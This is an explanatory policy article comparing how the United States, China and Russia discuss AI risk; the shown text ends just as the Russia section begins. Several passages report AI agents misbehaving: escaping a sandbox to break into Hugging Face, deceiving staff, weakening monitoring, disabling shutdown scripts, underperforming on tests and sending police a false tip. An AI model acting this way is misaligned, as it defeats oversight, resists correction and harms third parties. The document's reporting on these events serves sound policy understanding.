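# How AI risk is discussed in the United States, China and Russia, and what outsiders can know about it

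## Basic terms and the debate in the United States

Governments, scientists, companies and ordinary citizens in the United States, China and Russia talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), while the three states also want the technology for economic growth, military strength and influence abroad. American and Chinese companies build the most capable systems. Russia has a much smaller industry, and outsiders know far less about how people there discuss AI risk. Americans argue about it in open congressional hearings, in court and in company publications, nearly all of it in English. Readers abroad who follow the Chinese debate rely heavily on official texts and their translators. Observers usually compare the Chinese and Russian debates with the American one, although Americans disagree too widely about AI to have a single national position.

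### Frontier AI and its dangers

Most current worry concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and producing images. Frontier AI means the most capable of these at a given time. Because that group keeps changing, legislators need a firmer boundary. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed legislation covering companies that have trained a frontier model and earn at least $500 million a year. These criteria would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

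Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and no agreed test exists. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a written exchange among China specialists, calls AGI and artificial superintelligence "contentious and often vague ideas". Superintelligence normally means something beyond human ability, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to ban it, also apply the word to systems that only match human cognitive performance. Since September 2026, federal agencies have followed President Donald Trump's instruction to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an American official who uses the phrase may mean an ordinary chatbot.

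The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that people do with AI on purpose, for example through cyberattacks, fraud or biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot stop. Systemic risks include job losses and the erosion of human autonomy.

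An incident from July 2026 shows how close misuse and loss of control can be. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that during a test, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a criminal had ordered the same break-in, it would have been misuse. Here the system acted outside its developer's control, but people could still stop it, so the case falls well short of loss of control in the full sense.

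How a developer releases a model affects both dangers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machines. Nobody can recall the model after others have copied it, and a skilled user can retrain it to drop its safeguards. A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers can cut off access, as Anthropic did worldwide with two models in June 2026. The difference matters for any comparison with China, whose companies have made open-weight releases central to their competition with American rivals.

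### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers distinguish safety from security, but Chinese speakers use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, separates the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns the harm a system might do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that hostile forces in those surroundings might do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian because its vision is poor has a safety problem. If an attacker alters the car's software, the car has a security problem, which can cause the same accident.

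Zhao opens with the United Kingdom's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. English readers saw at once that its priorities had moved towards crime and national security, but a Chinese translator who uses the customary word translates both names the same way. Chinese engineers know the distinction, Zhao stresses, but they lack a short, stable way to mark it in titles, standards and checklists. He proposes a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

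Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choice influences what foreigners believe. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a draft national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, and its Chinese drafters gave it an English title with "security" in it. Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, preferred "safety" because they thought the drafters mostly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind. Either word can mislead an American reader, because the requirements are partly censorship and neither word suggests that. The first group of risks in the appendix is content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, and providers may not train on a source if over 5% of its data is "illegal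 and unhealthy". To learn what a Chinese official means by AI *anquan*, a reader has to look at the list of dangers in the document.

The English terms are not fixed either. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, warned in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that the change could narrow the focus to threats from adversaries.

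### The strands of the American debate

Some of the starkest warnings of catastrophe come from people who build the systems. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the promise. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment. On 23 September Altman told the United Nations Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash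 on Approach to AI*.

Some people distrust warnings about AI from those who sell it. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Four paying chatbot users sued, alleging that AI companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

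Safety advocates had a different complaint, about a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress and *Politico* published in October. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and that business interests had prevailed. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would reconsider the thresholds. People who all fear catastrophe evidently disagree a good deal about what to do. Sanders and Casar would prohibit superintelligence permanently, while Anthropic's draft would let developers make most decisions about releasing their models.

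Other critics care more about what AI already does to workers, children and consumers. The trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge objected to the June 2026 draft bill because it would have overridden some state laws. Software industry associations supported the draft. Critics have pursued these concerns mainly through the states. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on children's use of chatbots, on the energy and water that data centres consume, and on employers that rely solely on AI to decide whom to fire.

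Julian Gewirtz, a China specialist who served in the Biden White House, suspects that the public cares more about such issues, including effects on children and deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings), than about the biological and chemical weapons that safety researchers discuss. He offered this impression in conversation in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, without survey figures, but it is a useful caution against assuming that the country shares the researchers' priorities.

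The White House favors rapid AI development. In February 2026, Trump's delegation to a summit in India rejected global governance of AI and offered allies American exports as a way to achieve what it called AI sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). "Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a state can run without depending on foreign suppliers, so the term fits poorly with an offer of American exports. Trump has promised that his administration will do nothing to hold the industry back. Advocates of speed point to the economic benefits and argue that slower development at home would give China the lead.

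Some Americans put that last point above everything else, but it does not settle which policy to adopt. Trump invoked China when he moved against state AI laws in December 2025. The same month, his administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Members of both parties see such sales as helping a rival. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one of their bills, which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, argues that voluntary restraint will fail because companies and countries are competing, though he too wants oversight that leaves the United States able to compete.

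Party is a poor guide to people's views on AI policy. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and Newsom, a Democrat, both rejected Trump's order against state AI laws, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon criticised it. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, although Musk's own company had made no matching promise.

### Federal policy from 2023 to December 2026

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI, which set safety-testing requirements for prominent developers. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025. That month Trump also signed Executive Order 14179, which shifted federal policy away from strict risk mitigation and towards competitiveness and innovation (Levy and Perl, *Bounding the Black Box*, 2026).

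The new administration spent 2025 removing obstacles to AI development. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security. The plan's stated purpose was to win the "AI race", according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. In December Trump told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that kept them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026 he ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

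Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic changed the administration's course when it announced Mythos, a model it considered too destabilising for cybersecurity to release to the public, and briefed senior officials on it. Gewirtz says that Vice President JD Vance and other officials had openly mocked AI safety until then, but afterwards began to treat dangerous capabilities as something that already existed. Gewirtz worked for the other party, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) cites officials who gave a similar explanation for a draft order on reviewing models before release. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre access to unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024.

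Trump signed the order on 2 June. He asked developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners, and ruled out any compulsory licence. He had changed his mind, but only narrowly. The official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is almost entirely about hacking and cyber defence and does not mention loss of control.

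Events that month put the word "voluntary" in doubt. About two weeks after the order, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because someone had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amodei refused. The administration then imposed export controls, and Anthropic, which could not block only foreign users, shut off public access everywhere. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, at the White House's request, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small set of vetted organisations. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) judge in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the federal government had never intervened in the industry to this extent.

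The break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, and more incidents followed through the summer. By September the argument had moved from what criminals might do with AI to whether developers could control their own systems. Trump answered with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The companies undertook to set up four layers of control:

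- technical controls on what their models can do during training and use, including controls to keep models from hacking into outside systems;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

Two weeks after calling AI takeover a hoax, Trump signed a document about models that misbehave on their own. He described it as "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common auditor or a single method of testing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

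In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House announced no commitment on whether the auditors will publish anything.

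Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
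|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Approval needed before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

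The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have replaced, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not joined the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the present pace of AI development. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of all three bills will probably have to start again in the next Congress, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers.

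### Why outsiders can see so much of it

Much of the American record exists because Congress and regulators had the power to demand it. In early December, members of Congress publicly questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that may have reached China through a customer in Singapore. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents. Lawsuits also add to the record. A legal technology firm challenged the June export controls in court, Anthropic is contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Florida has asked for a court order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

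Securities law has a similar effect. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Companies list even unlikely dangers in such filings to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than Amodei's essay is. Still, it puts the company on record, and a rival or a court can quote it.

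Some information about companies and officials comes from leaks. Besides Anthropic's draft bill, reporters obtained a memo in which Altman told staff that the restricted release of GPT-5.6 was not OpenAI's preferred method. *The New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule.

Companies also publish findings about their own systems, some of them embarrassing. In October OpenAI reported that agents working on internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and weakened the company's monitoring. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. These reports are valuable, but the companies choose what to include and when to publish. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before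 it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents remain unreported when there is no such victim to announce them.

The American government is much less open than the companies' critics and competitors. The tests for deciding which models fall under the June order are classified. Dean Ball, the main author of the 2025 Action Plan, who has since joined OpenAI, complained in June that the conditions for government approval kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself". The White House shared its draft standards for reviewing frontier models with the laboratories in July, but not with the public. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026).

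## What the Chinese state says in laws, standards and speeches

Chinese officials publish a great deal about the dangers of AI, but much of it has no legal force. A foreign reader can easily mistake a committee's advice for a law, or one minister's essay for the view of the whole government.

### Who writes what, and whom it binds

Communist Party leaders set the direction of AI policy. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the state, rarely speaks about AI in public. Before July 2026, he had made his fullest remarks at study sessions of the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior Party officials, and outsiders saw only summaries, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, an exchange among China specialists. Speeches create no legal duties, but companies study them because they may benefit from following them.

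The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of the internet and AI, writes binding regulations, usually with other ministries. It is both a Party office and a government agency, and its staff appear under both names. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of a new safety framework, lists a data and technology centre of the CAC among the drafters. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the framework, uses the name of the Party's central cyberspace office in the title of an official from that centre.

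TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, supplies much of the technical detail. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, helps write standards and also tests models. The Foreign Ministry addresses other governments and the foreign press. The Ministry of State Security, which handles civilian intelligence, writes about threats from abroad. Each of these bodies has its own reasons for stressing some dangers over others.

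| Type of text | Usual author | Force | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping or the premier | None in law, but sets the direction | Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 |
| Law | The national legislature | Binding | Revised Cybersecurity Law, 2025 |
| Regulation | CAC and other ministries | Binding | Rules on AI companions, April 2026 |
| Mandatory national standard | Standards bodies such as TC260 | Binding | Safety of AI agents (in drafting) |
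| Joint guidelines | CAC and other ministries | Official guidance | AI agents, May 2026 |
| Technical framework | TC260 | Advice | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Research report | CAICT | Advice | Ranking of AI risks, November 2025 |

### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the broadest official list of AI dangers in China. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week. In its announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC described it as a technical document of the committee.

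The Framework is only advice, but TC260 has begun work on related standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the Framework. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the Framework to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect Chinese agencies to turn theirs into binding standards and rules much faster. They also conclude that it was meant mostly for Chinese agencies and developers, even though each version comes with an official English translation. One of their reasons is that the CAC launched version 2.0 at a domestic event when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly.

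TC260's own English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) translates *anquan* as "safety". This first version already covered a wide range of risks, including biased models, leaked personal data, deepfakes, job losses, data centres that use a lot of power, and students who rely on AI so much that they lose their creativity. It also covered catastrophic risks, such as malicious people using AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. The framework also said that no one could rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

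Version 2.0, in September 2025, covered both dangers in more detail. On weapons, it acknowledged that terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge through models that can look up outside documents, and it advised developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. On runaway AI, it added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a new appendix on trustworthy AI began with the principle that humans keep the final decision. Hong Yanqing, a law specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to existential risk one of the most important changes.

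TC260 also addressed open-weight models with some authority for the first time. It warned that a defect in a base model could spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. It proposed little beyond having developers assess more carefully how defects spread. Risk grading was also new. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists it among the main changes. Regulators in each sector are meant to grade a system by how intelligent it is, what it does and how many people use it.

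TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes incidents that the industry had reported. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Some broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their scores. This last description fits the Hugging Face case, though the framework names no company.

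In 2024 and 2025 TC260 treated AI escaping human control as a future scenario, but in 2026 it listed deceiving testers, hiding abilities, refusing instructions and taking unauthorised permissions as model defects, alongside hallucination. The preface says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction exceed what humans can foresee and control. It also calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risk.

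They criticize closed models as well as open-weight ones, because outsiders can't easily audit a model when its maker alone sets the safety rules and often doesn't explain them. A CAC official conceded to state media, CNR reported, that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Version 3.0 would combine companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot inspections by regulators.

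Much of the new material concerns agents and robots. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, an appendix provides for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A human would approve risky operations, and the operator would cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. The commentator compares this to managing staff from hiring to dismissal.

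Other entries would be unusual on an American list. OhmyNews mentions "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security. It also mentions a right not to be forced to take sides, which is among the principles for trustworthy AI. TC260 also counts foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI, because "individual countries" could cut off chips, software and services. This risk can appear in the same chapter as hallucination because *anquan* has a broad meaning.

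### What "loss of control" refers to

The usual Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), and TC260 applies it to quite different events. Version 2.0 has an entry on loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern there is that people will spread and misuse dangerous knowledge, which could happen even if the AI does exactly what its user asks.

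Version 2.0 also introduced "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle of governance. Here, "loss of control" refers to losing control of the AI systems themselves. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website described the principle as a guard against threats to human survival and referred to AI "breaking loose". In version 3.0, TC260 uses *shikong* both for agents that misbehave and for a single faulty robot that sets off accidents across a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles. For the most serious case, it uses a plainer phrase, AI that escapes human control. A count of *shikong* in Chinese policy texts will therefore combine references to weapons knowledge, industrial accidents and AI systems that defy human control.

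"Controllable" (可控), a word Chinese officials often use, is even vaguer. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A spokesman who promises "safe, reliable and controllable" AI may mean any or all of these.

### Binding rules and the missing AI law

The binding rules for companies deal mostly with other matters. Since August 2023, interim measures on generative AI have required providers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the CAC if their services are open to the public and could influence opinion. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer judge that China has made its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and jobs.

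The most detailed recent regulation covers AI companions, meaning services that offer continuous emotional interaction. The CAC and four other agencies issued it in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. The agencies otherwise relaxed their earlier draft, as shown in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that reports in English on Chinese AI safety. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide, whereas the final text requires the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final text also no longer covers tutoring bots and office assistants.

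Some binding rules apply earlier, at the research stage. Also in April, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions ordered universities, institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they start. Certain high-risk projects also need a review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final measures omit that condition. How strict the reviews will be depends on standards that CAICT and others have yet to write.

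China's advice on loss of control may become law through its rules for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260 had already published a 90-page study of agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, though Concordia AI found that it dealt mainly with everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. China has since begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world.

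China still has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Legislators have preferred to add AI clauses to existing laws. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law endorsed both AI development and safety but gave developers no new duties.

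Legal scholars have written three model laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of these efforts, wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend AI projects that could threaten human existence. He admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed. Two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed one, arguing that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. In August Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, but he did not promise a bill.

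### CAICT's ranking of the risks

Official lists of AI risks seldom rank them by importance, but CAICT did so in a 58-page report dated 24 November 2025. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the report's four authors came from CAICT, the industry ministry, an industry alliance and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They scored risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved.

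The authors ranked severe and likely harms that current systems already cause as high priority, but gave no examples. They ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as medium priority, because these are common but not very severe. They ranked loss of control and self-awareness in AGI as "medium-low". They considered the potential harm very great but unlikely in the near term, and advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

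This position is coherent and not dismissive, but it depends on the judgment that such behaviour was far off, a judgment made eight months before the Hugging Face break-in. TC260's version 3.0 lists some of the same behaviour among the defects of existing models. CAICT also added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its tests in the safety benchmark it released in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its analysts have not published a new ranking, so it is unclear whether they would still choose "medium-low".

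Although CAICT's president had publicly stressed the dangers of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the report did not discuss them. Three days later, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks involving AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this was the first document directly from the central government to single out those risks. The white paper's sections on biological and nuclear weapons do not mention AI.

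### From the premier to Xi Jinping

Over two years, increasingly senior officials took up the subject. Before 2024, no premier had attended the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, one of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). That July, Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC and argued that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

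Politicians still left the details to experts. At the CAC-organised World Internet Conference in November 2025, an expert committee wrote about AI risks to human survival, but the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not cover its safety.

Xi himself raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. On 17 July he gave the keynote speech at WAIC, his first appearance there in person. He opened with four questions, including how people should get along with "thinking machines", and then made four points. The first was about openness and innovation, and the second was about risk. He said China should build laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026),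 published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. As part of this point, he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, evidently referring to American controls. He also promised training places for developing countries and celebrated a new international body based in Shanghai.

The ministry's English summary does not include Xi's statement that, with AI advancing so quickly, "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes it. MIRI, an American institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection is probably favourable. But the quotation is consistent with Arcesati's account, which describes the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The summary is condensed,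 and nothing suggests that the ministry hid the line, but a foreigner who read only the summary would have missed the newest thing in the speech.

The speech also shows how leaders and experts adopt each other's language. Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks, and both terms are headings in TC260's Framework. Two months later TC260 cited his four questions in the preface to version 3.0 and copied his list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word into its principles.

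Analysts disagree about how significant this is. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", noting that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. She thinks Chinese officials have more reason to address the subject now that their companies' models are near the frontier, but leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter testing before models are released. Arcesati doubts that the leaders share foreign safety researchers' worries about models with the wrong goals. An essay published in the Party's leading theory journal the day before the speech treated human control more broadly, as including people's own judgment and power in an age of AI.

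### September 2026

Chinese officials spoke about AI risk unusually often in the first half of September, as Americans argued over a slowdown and the two governments prepared for talks. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments, evade safety limits and attack real systems. She was describing an incident that had just happened at an American company. On 10 September Concordia AI headlined a brief with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and risks from combining AI with biology.

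Three days later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six principal risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). While Wang worried about what a model might do on its own, Chen worried about how foreigners might use one, and warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

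Officials and state media were unsympathetic to the American proposals to slow down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that *China Daily* called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and that *Global Times* referred to a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September, the day TC260 released version 3.0, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering".

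A day later a journalist asked how China assessed the risk that people would use AI to make biological weapons. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) gives Guo's full reply. He spoke of multilateral governance, mentioned the new Framework and repeated Xi's point that faster progress demands better measures against loss of control, but he did not mention biology. The Chinese word is again *shikong*, which the English version in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) renders as "getting out of control". The regulator's technical staff evidently discuss these dangers more concretely than the diplomats do, but foreigners mostly hear from the diplomats.

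### Is safety a growing priority, or a name for political control?

The texts partly support the view of some observers that safety is a growing priority of the Chinese state. The lists have become longer and more concrete, and by 2026 Xi himself was speaking of dangers that TC260 had described as hypothetical in 2024. A participant in a May 2026 conversation on ChinaTalk said that safety had risen much higher on the agenda, but that Chinese leaders had not made up their minds about it. Officials have not yet imposed a binding rule on loss of control that would delay a model or make a company spend heavily, and when industry found the draft on AI companions hard to carry out, the regulators gave way.

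A more sceptical reading is that "safety" mainly means political control, and that growth comes first anyway. The binding rules fit this reading well. CAICT itself observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests give more weight to frontier risks. Yet political control cannot explain everything in the Framework, since a model that disables its own shutdown script has not broken a censorship rule. Concerns about political control and frontier risks can also support each other. Sheehan and Singer list among the Party's fears that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's".

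The sceptics are largely right that China puts growth ahead of risk. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" in the opening paragraph of its principles, though in the same sentence it makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. In Shanghai, Xi also spoke about development before risk. He encouraged open source, despite the risks that TC260 had set out. Concordia AI summed up the export controls that followed in October as "not the end of open weight".

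The same test gives a similar result for Washington, since Trump's June order and September accord are both voluntary. But Beijing already has regulators who can tell AI companies what to do, and a mandatory standard on agents would give them something to enforce. The standard's wording will be better evidence of Beijing's priorities than another speech, especially if it requires developers to prove that a person can stop an agent that resists.

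## What the Russian state says and what it wants from AI

Foreign readers depend on Russian presidential decrees and speeches, one short law from 2026, and news agencies, some of them state-owned. None of these is as detailed as TC260's yearly list of AI dangers. They show well enough what the Kremlin wants people to hear, but are weaker evidence of what officials say to each other.

### Who makes AI policy

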